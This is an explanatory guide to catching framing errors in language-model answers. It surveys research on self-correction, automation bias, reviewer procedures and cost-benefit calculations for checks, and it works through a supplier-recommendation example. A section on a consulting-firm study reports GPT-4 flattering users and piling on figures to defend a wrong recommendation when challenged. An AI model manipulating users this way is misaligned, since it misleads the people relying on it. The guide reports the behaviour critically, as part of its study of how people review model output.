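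Discussion between models does not make their errors independent. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems. After two rounds and nine replies, the copies were right 83.0% of the time, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine separate replies. The test used a single old model, so the result is weak evidence about debates between different models.

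Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because it helps the user find the assumption to check. When one model answers that the company can deduct depreciation and another answers that it can't, the accountant should ask each to state its assumption about ownership and then check the contract, since a vote among models wouldn't establish who owns the asset.

If the review finds a fault, writing a new answer is usually better than picking the best existing one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) compared the two approaches using two models on eight tests. Writing new answers based on the review findings beat choosing among the old ones in nine of 16 settings, tied in four and did worse in three. When all five original programs were wrong, writing new ones produced a correct program in 15.4% of cases with a Gemma model and 3.3% with a Qwen model.

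### Adding an external test

In the 2023 experiments, the known answers helped mostly by keeping the model from changing answers that were already correct. An external test can partly serve the same purpose. A programmer can run the code, an engineer can recalculate the load, and a lawyer can look up the case. Even before Deng, Li and colleagues trained their model to find faulty programs, it improved greatly once it could run its own tests.

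However, testing the calculation does not test the framing, so the accountant also needs to check who owns the vans, for example by searching the contracts for their registration numbers. A reviewer can help design this check if given the instruction "Name one thing we could look up that would show this answer solves the wrong problem."

### Two prompts that helped in mathematics

A model may get some of the benefit of a review before it writes its first answer if it is told the likely errors in advance. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, sorted the mistakes Llama 3.3 70B had made on 583 mathematics problems into 21 types. They then wrote five questions for the model to consider at each step, including whether it had extracted every condition in the text and whether it had added its own assumptions. The table shows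 the average number of wrong answers on 4,300 problems from the same collection, including some of the 583.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | "Pay particular attention" | Two broad error types | Five specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,111 | 1,105 | 1,102 | 1,079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 692 | 596 | 474 | 443 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,058 | 2,068 | 2,067 | 2,022 |

Accuracy was highest with the five questions on all three models, and the differences were statistically significant. Llama and Gemma gained less than one percentage point. Qwen3 gained nearly six, but most of that came with the two broad error types, and even a vague request for attention helped. Because the scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, part of Qwen3's gain may come from a change in how it wrote its answers. Errors found in one model's work also helped to improve two others, which suggests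 that the models share some of their mistakes.

Of the mistakes Yoshida and colleagues classified, 53 involved ignoring a stated condition, 31 inventing one and 27 misinterpreting one. All of these resemble framing errors. One problem asked for the smallest possible number of eggs in a collection and said there were at least 200. The model answered 157 with the ordinary prompt, but when given the five questions it checked that condition and answered 313. Yoshida and colleagues don't report which types of error became rarer, though. The warning against added assumptions could also do harm outside mathematics, since the car-wash question can't be answered correctly without an unstated assumption.

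An earlier version of the idea is another reason for caution. *Error Reflection Prompting* (Li, Yraola and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sample problems with a wrong answer, an explanation of the error and a corrected answer. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.8%, but GPT-4's rose only from 95.4% to 95.7%. Commonsense questions that require unstated intermediate steps are closer to framing errors than the mathematics is. On those questions, adding named error categories to the samples lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 80.0% to 76.0%.

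The other method has the model verify a guess before it solves the problem. Wu and Yao told models that the answer might be 1, or one of the listed options, and asked them to check this first. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say at once that the ball costs 10 cents. If the model first tests the guess that the ball costs $1, the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3, not $1.10. The model has then written out both conditions before it looks for the correct answer, 5 cents.

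Accuracy rose for every model tested. Llama 3.1 8B went from 84.2% to 88.6% on school mathematics and from 45.6% to 52.6% on harder problems, while Qwen2.5 72B gained only one point on graduate-level science. The replies were roughly 20% to 50% longer. Gemini 3 Pro made about 30% fewer errors on the science questions and reached 94.9%, but the set has only 198 questions, so the difference is about four answers.

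Wu and Yao offer a proof that checking a guess first cannot make the right answer less likely, assuming that a model will follow any condition it has written down. Their own examples include cases where this assumption fails. One model rejected the guess in a problem about a house, then misread "increased the value by 150%" and got the profit wrong, although it had solved the problem correctly without the guess. On the car-wash question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the constraint and then ignored it.

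The method could in principle expose a framing error, because asking whether "walk" would get the car washed directs attention to the purpose, but nobody has tested this. A fair test should be paired and vary the guess, since a model that rejected every suggestion would score very well whenever the suggestion was wrong. The guess should also be arbitrary, and the prompt should say that it may be wrong, because users' mistaken hints did harm in the tests by Nam and colleagues.

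### An accountant's audit routine for agents

*I applied Audit standards to LLM agents. It reliably exposes hidden assumptions* describes a routine, borrowed from auditing, for checking a finished task or a plan. Its writer, an accountant, was building a bookkeeping site with an agent and could not read the code. The agent had spent a day failing to fix a bug that logged the user out at random.

1. The model breaks the task into the separate actions it requires, and breaks those down further.
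2. It matches each action to the resources and knowledge the action needs.
3. For each match, it states whether anyone can verify it and how to repeat the verification.
4. It marks whatever it cannot verify as missing.
5. It combines the duplicates into a list of missing resources, unstated assumptions and unspecified settings, which the user or the agent then supplies.

On the first attempt, the accountant went down five levels and got more than 120 actions, about 70% of them marked as missing. Many of these gaps were repeats of the same few.

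This is one person's experience, without a comparison to a simpler request, and it is unclear from the account how many of the missing items were related to the bug. The same model listed the actions and judged the evidence, so it could overlook an action or accept a source that does not support the action. Five levels is also far more than most users could check. A lighter version would cover only actions that move money, change records or reach someone outside the firm, and ask the agent to attach the document behind each one. A person can then check whether a few of those documents support what the agent did.

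## Having a professional review the answer

A professional can catch errors that a model misses, often because they know something that nobody wrote down. For example, an accountant may remember that the company stopped buying vans two years ago. But a reviewer who reads the model's answer first can easily adopt the answer's interpretation of the task. If that interpretation is wrong, the reviewer will check the arithmetic without noticing that the answer solves the wrong problem.

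### Writing down what to expect

In the procedure below, the reviewer decides what a good answer would look like before seeing the model's.

1. Read the original request and its documents, leaving the model's answer closed.
2. Write down the objective, the form the answer should take, and two or three conditions that would change it.
3. Read the model's conclusion and compare it with the notes.
4. Look up any important difference in the documents, without asking the model to explain it.
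5. Read the model's reasoning last, then record the verdict and the passage or figure behind it.

Suppose the accountant passes the question about the delivery vans to a colleague, with the model's answer in a separate file. Before opening the file, the colleague notes that the answer should be a single figure for the amount the company may deduct on this year's return, with the tax rule behind it. He also notes that the figure would change if the company didn't own the vans, bought some of them partway through the year or let staff use them privately. He then opens the model's answer and finds an eight-year depreciation schedule. It has the wrong form and doesn't mention ownership, so he checks the contract file and finds the lease. If he had read the schedule first, he might have spent his time checking the depreciation rate, which was correct.

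The reviewer's notes can be wrong too. He may have misread the request or forgotten a condition that the model accounted for, so a difference between his notes and the answer only shows him where to look for a mistake.

The reviewer should read any note the model wrote for him only after step 2, because the note reflects the model's interpretation of the task. Working out the whole answer independently would be a stronger check, but it would use up most of the time the model saved.

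This recommended procedure has not itself been tested. The evidence for it comes from experiments on how seeing a model's answer affects people's judgement.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it against other evidence. People may act on a wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the output didn't include it. Framing errors make such oversights likely, since if a model misses the lease, its answer won't include it.

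Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania ran experiments on how readily people accept a chatbot's mistakes. Participants answered reasoning and knowledge questions, and as Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports, they tended to take ChatGPT's output at face value even when it was wrong. According to AI Productivity's *UPenn Study*, 359 participants who could choose to consult the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. This difference of 13 percentage points can be compared with the selectivity measured on CORE-100, because it measures how much people's acceptance depended on whether the advice was right.

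### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Reviewers sometimes have to admit that they can't tell whether an answer is right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that measured whether people choose to admit this. Shaw and Nave did not measure that choice.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers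 repeated the experiment with wrong answers generated beforehand. This time, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Two more experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They were told these stakes once in Study 2 and reminded of them before every question in Study 3.

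| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

If the last two columns are shares of all the questions, access to the model raised the share of wrong answers in Study 3 from 40% to 87% when no money was at stake and from 32% to 76% when it was. On that assumption, people who played for money lost about 36 cents each over the six questions with the model and 3 cents without it, and they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

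The financial stakes made people with access to the model answer more accurately and consult it less often. In Study 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27 without the stakes. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would have less effect on how often people declined to answer if they had access to the model, but they found no sign of this. In Study 3, the stakes raised the share of declined questions by nine percentage points without the model and six with it.

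People's confidence may explain why the stakes did so little to bring back "I don't know". Suppose a right answer gains G and a wrong one costs L. Answering pays only if the chance p of being right is high enough:

p > L / (G + L)

When the gain from a correct answer equals the loss from a wrong one, the threshold for going ahead is 50% confidence. In Study 2, people playing for money reported an average confidence of 73.5 with the model and 37.7 without it. If they meant those numbers as percentages, people with the model acted sensibly on what they believed, but they were overconfident, since only 17% of their answers were correct. A penalty nine times the gain would raise the threshold to 90%, but a reviewer who is certain would still go ahead. Reminding professionals that errors are serious may therefore do little once a fluent answer has convinced them.

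In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically. People who saw it declined 1% of the questions without stakes and 7% of those with stakes, while people who received no advice declined 35% and 39%. Reviewers are usually in the same position as those who saw the advice, because the model's answer arrives with the file. This result is the experiments' best support for keeping the answer closed at first, although none of the participants wrote notes before seeing the advice.

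Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such poor advice isn't sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants may have had good reason to expect the model to be right, since chatbots answer many factual questions correctly. When the researchers put the questions to three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The results show how much harm wrong advice can do, but not how often models give it.

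Film trivia also differs greatly from professional work, where a reviewer has documents to consult and a reputation to protect. According to IBM Think's interview with Capraro, the paper had not been peer reviewed, and its experiments did not test any safeguards, such as source links, competing answers or required human review.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

A reviewer who doubts an answer may be tempted to argue with the model. The best-known study of professionals doing this grew out of a randomised experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) with 758 consultants in May and June 2023. Of these, 373 worked on a business case that the researchers had chosen to be beyond GPT-4's ability. They had up to an hour to read interviews and a spreadsheet about a fictional clothing company and recommend one of its three brands for investment.

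Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to give the correct recommendation than those without it, according to *The source list*, an online catalogue of AI research. This is direct evidence that a model can make professionals' work worse on a task it handles badly. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) reports that even highly skilled workers struggled to judge what the model could and couldn't do well.

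Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues then examined how GPT-4 replied when consultants tried to validate its recommendations. According to State of AI's summary, the consultants checked facts, exposed inconsistencies and pushed back with alternatives. The researchers classified the replies using Aristotle's three kinds of appeal.

- Ethos is an appeal to credibility. The model apologised for an error while treating it as minor, made a show of its calculations, or blamed the user for not supplying the data.
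- Logos is an appeal to logic. The model added comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported its original recommendation.
- Pathos is an appeal to emotion. The model praised the consultant's judgement, copied their wording and wrote about the work as something "we" were doing together.

In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh reports that GPT-4 kept its conclusion and escalated in three stages. It first added statistics and other supporting information. When the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised greater effort. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of all three appeals. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

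#### How many consultants took part

Walsh says the study covered 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from the training company Skills4Good AI, also gives 244 and adds that they made 132 attempts at validation.

These figures probably describe different groups. Most likely, 244 consultants had GPT-4 for this business case, and 72 of them tried to validate its output, making 132 attempts in total. Losey (2024), in *Report on the First Scientific Experiment*, had already used the number 244 for the original experiment before the validation study, though for a different set of tasks. The number of prompts also supports this reading. If 72 consultants had sent all 4,339 prompts in an hour-long task, each would have sent about one a minute, whereas 244 consultants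 would have sent about 18 each during the hour. If this reading is right, about seven in ten consultants never challenged the model in the conversation. The figure of 132 is the least certain because it comes only from the newsletter.

#### Objections to the study

Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, finds both GPT-4 and the account of rhetoric dated. GPT-4 is from 2023, and newer models may well respond differently. In the tests described earlier, some recent models gave up their answers under pressure and others kept them.

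Downes also doubts that the business case has a correct answer. He points out that a business student might reasonably defend a recommendation against a professor's judgement. In the original experiment, graders scored each recommendation as correct or incorrect, and BCG consultants and GPT-4 agreed on more than 95% of the scores. This partly answers his doubt, but it shows only that the graders could apply an answer key consistently, and a different brand might still have been a defensible choice.

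The study also lacks a comparison group for the tactics. State of AI reports that appeals to credibility increased after validation attempts, so the researchers seem to have compared replies before and after a challenge. But GPT-4 might have added tables and reassurance when answering any follow-up question. To show that the challenge caused the change, the researchers would need replies to neutral requests at the same point in similar conversations. They would also need replies to challenges where the original recommendation was correct, since a model should defend a sound answer with more evidence.

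The effect on the consultants is less clear than the change in the replies. The publisher's summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* warns that large amounts of unrequested data "could overwhelm" users and lead them to override their own judgement. This is plausible and consistent with the 19-point loss of accuracy, but consultants who accepted GPT-4's first answer without questioning it would have produced the same loss.

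The practical advice still holds despite most of these objections. A model may defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one, so its reaction to a challenge is poor evidence of whether the answer was correct. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat, and Skills4Good AI gives the example of a lawyer who doubts a case the model has cited and asks it to check again. The reply is three times as long and adds three more authorities. She discovers that the case applies to consumer contracts, while hers is commercial, only when she reads the decision. The newsletter, which promotes the company's own audit method, also makes the useful suggestion that reviewers treat it as a warning sign when they start judging the model's reply to the challenge instead of the original claim.

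### Warnings, first answers and arguments for both sides

Telling reviewers to be sceptical may not help. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested this in two experiments. People classified images with advice from an AI system, and the researchers made the advice steadily worse. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that the call for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to lower it.

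A warning that includes a number may work better. In a medical experiment, participants learned either an AI system's accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error did more to stop them from following incorrect suggestions. The two results can both be true, because people who trust a system less may reject its correct suggestions as well as its incorrect ones.

A rough calculation shows how a warning could lead a reviewer to reject many more right answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a reviewer accepts 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, close to the rates Shaw and Nave observed. The reviewer then accepts eight wrong answers and rejects about six right ones. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points, the reviewer accepts six wrong answers and rejects about 24 right ones.

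| | Errors accepted | Sound answers questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 8 | 6 |
| With the warning | 6 | 24 |

With the warning, reviewers catch two more errors but also raise 18 more false challenges. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be and how long a challenge takes to resolve.

Having people commit to an answer first is closer to the procedure at the start of this section. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after seeing advice from a GPT model. Neither the correctness of the advice nor a written justification significantly affected how much weight students gave it. Everyone answered first, so the study can't show whether that step reduced reliance on the model, but it shows that a first answer doesn't by itself enable people to tell good advice from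 bad. A student who had guessed had little to compare the advice with. The reviewer's notes are meant to make the comparison more specific by listing conditions that the reviewer can look up.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people checked a model they knew was usually, but not always, right. The procedures tested had no overall advantage, but in the first study, people who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate on the cases where the model was wrong. With a model that is usually right, even a small drop in accuracy on the many correct answers could cancel this gain. Arguments for both sides may therefore suit cases where there is already some reason for doubt, or where missing an error would be much worse than wrongly challenging a correct answer.

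Chakraborty, Connolly and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about a simple reminder. In *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, they report that prompting users to review a model's output can improve its quality. A reminder makes people more likely to check the output, which helps if the error is visible in the text, but it doesn't tell them to look for a condition that the text leaves out.

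Few of the people in these experiments, apart from the BCG consultants, were professionals judging work in their own field. The results also don't show whether a written checklist, or a delay before the model's answer appears, would work better than a warning.

### Assistants designed to make people think

Another approach changes the assistant so that the user has to do some of the reasoning. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared an ordinary assistant with three alternatives, whose designs were based partly on interviews with 16 students. One student said that seeing an answer they knew to be wrong would make them "stay and think".

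The first alternative used "future-self explanations", apparently inspired by students who wanted to talk to a more knowledgeable version of themselves. The second used contrastive learning, in which students compare different solutions, and the third gave hints. Eighty-five participants at European universities each used one version to understand an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle.

People who used the ordinary assistant felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Future-self explanations took more mental effort, and with them people judged their own understanding most accurately. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains without a proportional rise in frustration.

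None of the three is an assistant that argues against the user's conclusion, though contrastive learning comes closest. The study also measured learning, and a reviewer who learns little from an answer can still notice that it solves the wrong problem. The study is relevant because of the gap between confidence and understanding. A reviewer who finds a model's explanation clear may think they have checked it.

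Eleftheriou and colleagues also describe earlier designs that are closer to professional review. Sarkar and colleagues built a spreadsheet tool that follows each suggestion with a "provocation", a short critique that raises possible problems or alternatives. The critiques led users to pause and think before accepting the suggestion. Danry and colleagues found that people became better at spotting flawed reasoning when a model phrased its explanations as questions. In the accountant's case, the assistant would ask "Does the company own these vans?" instead of stating that the company may depreciate them. Other studies, however, found that such questions made people more engaged without improving what they learned.

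All of these designs depend on the model to identify the right issue. An assistant that has overlooked the question of ownership is unlikely to raise it, and a provocation about the depreciation rate could make the reviewer feel thorough even though the ownership error remains.

### How academic researchers check answers

Academic researchers check sources as part of their job, so their habits give some idea of what careful reviewers do unprompted. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use a language model for tasks the participants had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. Each participant worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions. The study team told participants the study was about information-seeking and revealed its interest in verification only afterwards,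 so that they wouldn't check more than usual.

The participants compared the model's reply with their prompt, checked claims against the cited source, and assessed whether each reference was genuine and had any authority. Seven factors influenced whether they checked, and sometimes they did not.

The tools often made checking harder. Some replies did not make clear where a claim came from, and others did not faithfully represent the source they cited. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than they referred to in the text, so users had to work out which source supported which claim. Gemini had a built-in feature for double-checking its replies, but none of its users tried it.

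Most of these checks concern facts and sources. They can expose an invented paper but may miss a review of the wrong literature, since every paper it cites may be real. Comparing the answer with the prompt is the most relevant check for framing errors, but it works only if the prompt states what the researcher needs. Sixteen participants are too few to show how common any of these habits is, and many of them used GPT-4o, now an old model.

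### Assumption harvesting

The reviewer's notes cover conditions the reviewer thought of before opening the answer. After opening it, the reviewer can also look for assumptions in the answer itself. Cheng's *Assumption Harvesting* describes a workshop that teaches people to read this way. Participants ask what an answer is optimising for, what must be true for the recommendation to make sense, and which constraints or values it takes for granted. They then follow a four-step routine.

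1. Audit: ask the model which assumptions the answer relies on.
2. Scan: decide which of them do not fit the situation.
3. Clarify: ask the model to explain any that are unclear.
4. Resolve: answer the questions that matter most.

They repeat the routine until further clarification is unlikely to change their next decision. The workshop also teaches them to keep alternative lines of reasoning in separate conversations, to have a model argue against the current answer, and to go back to an earlier turn when the conversation has come to rely on a bad assumption.

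Before the workshop, participants saw a model's output and then a list of its assumptions. They could often pick out the ones that were fragile or likely to change the recommendation, such as the intended audience or the budget. Yet none described looking for assumptions systematically in their own work. This suggests that people need more help finding assumptions than judging them. If so, it is useful to have the model list its assumptions even when a professional will judge them.

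The evidence for the workshop itself is slight. Cheng taught it to eight students and early-career professionals in Taipei, in two sessions of three and a half hours. Some of them later reported that they read fluent answers more sceptically and thought more about the assumptions behind them. They were volunteers describing their own habits to the person who designed and taught the workshop, and there was no comparison group. Cheng claims only that the format is workable, not that it improves decisions.

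None of the studies described here measured whether restating the objective or listing assumptions prevents serious errors in real work. Tests of these routines on models used prepared questions and tasks. The BCG experiment had professionals work on a realistic case, but it tested access to GPT-4 rather than a way of reviewing its output. No study timed a professional reviewer following such a routine, so it is unknown how much the routine helps in practice or how long it takes.

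## Choosing and testing a procedure for a particular job

An organisation that wants to use these routines has to estimate how often the model answers the wrong question in its own work, how many of those errors a check catches, and how often the check makes a correct answer wrong.

### When a check is worth running

The net benefit of a check per task is

net benefit = L × [e × d − (1 − e) × f × w] − (1 − e) × f × c − k

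The table defines the symbols and gives invented figures for a purchasing department that has a model recommend suppliers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of answers with a framing error | 0.04 |
| d | Share of those errors that the check catches and someone corrects | 0.5 |
| f | Share of right answers that the check challenges | 0.10 |
| w | Share of those false challenges that turn a right answer into a wrong one | 0.10 |
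| L | Loss from one wrong answer | $5,000 |
| c | Cost of handling one false challenge | $60 |
| k | Cost of running the check once | $3 |

Over 10,000 tasks, the model makes 400 framing errors, and the check removes 200 of them. The check also flags 960 of the 9,600 right answers, and 96 of those become wrong. The department therefore gets 104 fewer wrong answers, which is worth $520,000. Subtracting $57,600 for handling false alarms and $30,000 for running the check leaves a net benefit of about $43 per task.

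If w is 0.25 instead, the check makes 240 right answers wrong and still corrects only 200 wrong ones. The bracketed part of the formula is then negative, so the check does harm however high the stakes. It loses about $29 per task when an error costs $5,000 and about $209 when an error costs $50,000. With the other figures unchanged, the bracketed part is negative whenever w exceeds about 21%.

The simplified formula assumes that an error the check creates is as harmful as one it misses, and it leaves out the work of handling justified challenges.

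A check that objects indiscriminately challenges right and wrong answers equally often. If r is the share of challenged errors that someone then corrects, d equals f × r, and the bracket becomes

f × [e × r − (1 − e) × w]

How often the check objects no longer affects whether it helps or harms, only by how much. If 4% of answers contain errors, then even with perfect correction (r = 1), the check helps only if fewer than about one in 24 false challenges spoils a correct answer. Making a harmful check stricter only increases the harm. Requiring evidence before anyone changes an answer is more useful, because it lowers w, the share of false challenges that spoil a correct answer.

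The rates at which a check corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones are specific to a particular setup rather than to a model. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by Mistral for each of 500 arithmetic problems, and Llama corrected 32 answers and spoiled 114. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 and spoiled 10.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers without new evidence. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang separately compared five instructions on yes/no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. More forceful requests to switch answers introduced more errors than they corrected.

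Repeating a check can also make the results worse. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), most models judged their own answers with 60% to 80% accuracy. Because they were poor at recognising right answers, repeated rounds of correction generally made more answers wrong than they fixed.

A check is more likely to be worthwhile on tasks where errors are common. Suppose the department runs its harmful check (w = 0.25) only on purchases from new suppliers, where 20% of answers contain a framing error. If the other rates stay the same, the check gains about $392 per task. But the rule that triggers the check has to pick the right tasks. Zhang tested software that used the first answer to decide whether to request a revision. For one model on the reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to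 86.0%. For another model on questions about causes, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision produced none of that gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that the software was tested on fresh questions.

### A supplier recommendation from request to sign-off

In this invented example, a food company's buyer writes to a model: "Recommend one of the three attached quotes for 40,000 plastic trays for our chilled meals. We need them by 1 June." Alder quotes $4,400, Birch $5,200 and Cray $6,400, and all three offer delivery in time.

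The company's contract with a supermarket requires a current food-safety certificate from the maker of any packaging that touches food, and Alder doesn't have one. Neither the request nor the quotes mention this, so Alder looks like the obvious choice.

1. **The buyer asks for the objective and conditions.** She adds to the request: "Do not recommend anyone yet. State in one sentence what this purchase must achieve. List up to five conditions that could rule out a supplier. Mark each as stated, inferred or unknown, and name the document that would settle it." The model lists the delivery date as stated. It marks two conditions as unknown: whether the trays fit the sealing machine, and whether customers require a certificate.
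2. **People settle the unknowns.** The buyer confirms from the machine's manual that all the trays fit. She finds the certificate clause in the supermarket contract and takes it to the quality manager, who decides that it covers these trays.
3. **The model recommends.** In a new conversation, the buyer supplies the request, the documents and the confirmed conditions. She writes: "Recommend the cheapest supplier that meets every confirmed condition. Quote the passage that proves each one, and say if a document is missing. Give your recommendation last." The model recommends Birch.
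4. **A second model reviews.** It first receives everything except the recommendation and writes down what a correct one must satisfy. The buyer then sends the recommendation with the instruction: "List any condition this fails and quote the passage that shows it. If you have no passage, write 'no supported objection'." The model quotes a line in Birch's terms that calls delivery dates estimates. Birch confirms the date in writing, so the recommendation stands and the buyer records a false challenge.
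5. **The purchasing manager decides.** Before opening the recommendation, she has noted that the supplier must hold the certificate and deliver by 1 June. She checks that Birch's certificate names the factory that will make the trays and will still be valid when it makes them. Then she signs the order.

If the model had left the certificate off its list, the buyer might never have opened the contract, and the second model might have omitted the certificate too. The purchasing manager's own notes would then have been the last remaining check.

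In the matched version, the buyer asks for trays "for sorting machine parts" instead of "for our chilled meals". The contract clause doesn't apply, so Alder is the right choice.

| Record | Trays for chilled meals | Trays for machine parts |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Trays the company can use for meals it sells, by 1 June | Trays that hold machine parts, by 1 June |
| Certificate | Required by the supermarket contract | Not required, because the clause covers only food packaging |
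| Decided by | Quality manager | Quality manager |
| Recommendation | Birch, $5,200 | Alder, $4,400 |
| Objection in review | Delivery date is only an estimate | Alder has no certificate |
| Result of checking it | Birch confirmed the date | The clause does not apply |
| Signed off by | Purchasing manager | Purchasing manager |

If the buyer accepted the objection in the last column, she would switch to Birch and waste $800, which would count towards w in the formula. The department should also save the prompts, each model's name and version, and the recommendation from before the review, because without that recommendation nobody can tell whether the review helped.

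### Designing an in-house test

Records like these can become test cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, a manageable number for most departments. The recommendation is based on the experience of a company that sells models, not on a controlled comparison.

Each past case used to test a procedure needs a known outcome and should include only the documents that were available at the time. A later email complaining about a missing certificate, for example, would give the answer away. Anthropic suggests keeping a task only if two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes. It also says that a task every run fails is usually faulty. That rule should be applied carefully to framing errors, because most models in Opper's test failed the car-wash question every time. Having a colleague solve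 the case from the same documents is a better way to check whether it is fair.

**Matched versions.** Each case also needs a version with the constraint removed by one small edit, so that the test measures selectivity. Colleagues should confirm the right answer to each version without having seen the other. The team should settle the cases and scoring rules before running any model, or it may be tempted to drop cases that its favourite procedure gets wrong.

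**Conditions to compare.** The main comparison is between the ordinary prompt and the same prompt with the procedure added. Two more conditions help to interpret the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and a control with a known effect. A department can likewise run the ordinary prompt twice to see how much results vary by chance, and add a condition that states the constraint outright. If stating the constraint doesn't help either, the cases or the grading may be at fault.

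**The production prompt.** The test should use the complete product, because a procedure that works in a short prompt can fail in a long one. Other parts of the software can also interfere. While investigating InterviewMate, Jo found that a bug had made it treat "should i walk or drive" as nearly identical to "tell me about yourself" because both have 22 characters. The product could then return a stored answer without calling the model. Model settings also matter. In Jo's experiment, specifying the model's randomness switched off its extended thinking.

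**Repeated runs.** One run per case isn't enough, because the answer may differ next time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. But each extra run helps less than the one before. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), where question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, so adding new cases soon becomes more useful.

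**Blind grading.** The grader should see the question, the right answer and the final recommendation, but not which prompt produced it. The list of conditions should therefore be removed from the reply, because it would reveal the procedure. If the grader is a model, its instructions must match the version of the question being graded, or it may enforce a constraint that was edited out. People who regraded replies from the stress test by Li and colleagues agreed with its automatic judge 89% to 97% of the time on most prompts, but only 75% to 87% of the time on prompts where the constraint had been removed.

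For each case, the team should record whether the answer was right before and after the procedure, then count the wrong answers it fixed and the right answers it spoiled. Accuracy totals show only the difference between these two counts. Reitich points out that in one of the 2023 self-correction tests, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. The review could have fixed zero to nine wrong answers and spoiled eight to 17 right ones.

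Results for different kinds of work should also stay separate. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, a single pair of rates for all problems predicted accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points on average when the mix of problems stayed the same. When the mix shifted to problems of a single depth, the average error grew to 7.1 points, while rates measured separately at each depth had an average error of 3.8 points. A procedure tested on packaging orders may also perform differently on service contracts.

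The team should rerun the same cases after every model change and any substantial prompt change. Jo's short STAR prompt did better on the newer version of Claude, but an update could also make a procedure worse or unnecessary. Anthropic recommends keeping solved cases as a regression suite, a set of tests that the system should continue to pass. The team can add new failures from ordinary work to it.

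### How many cases the test needs

A department might prefer to introduce the check and count errors in live work. Framing errors are too rare for that to be quick. The number of tasks needed in each group, with and without the check, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real) and the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140 tasks per group. At 20 tasks a week in total, that is more than two years, during which the model will probably change. Some errors also come to light only months after the work is finished.

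If the department knew that its error rate was exactly 4%, it could test a single group against that figure. It would need about 630 tasks, according to the method in *Sample sizes required*, part of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. But departments rarely know their old rate so precisely, and a change in the work during the test could look like an effect of the check.

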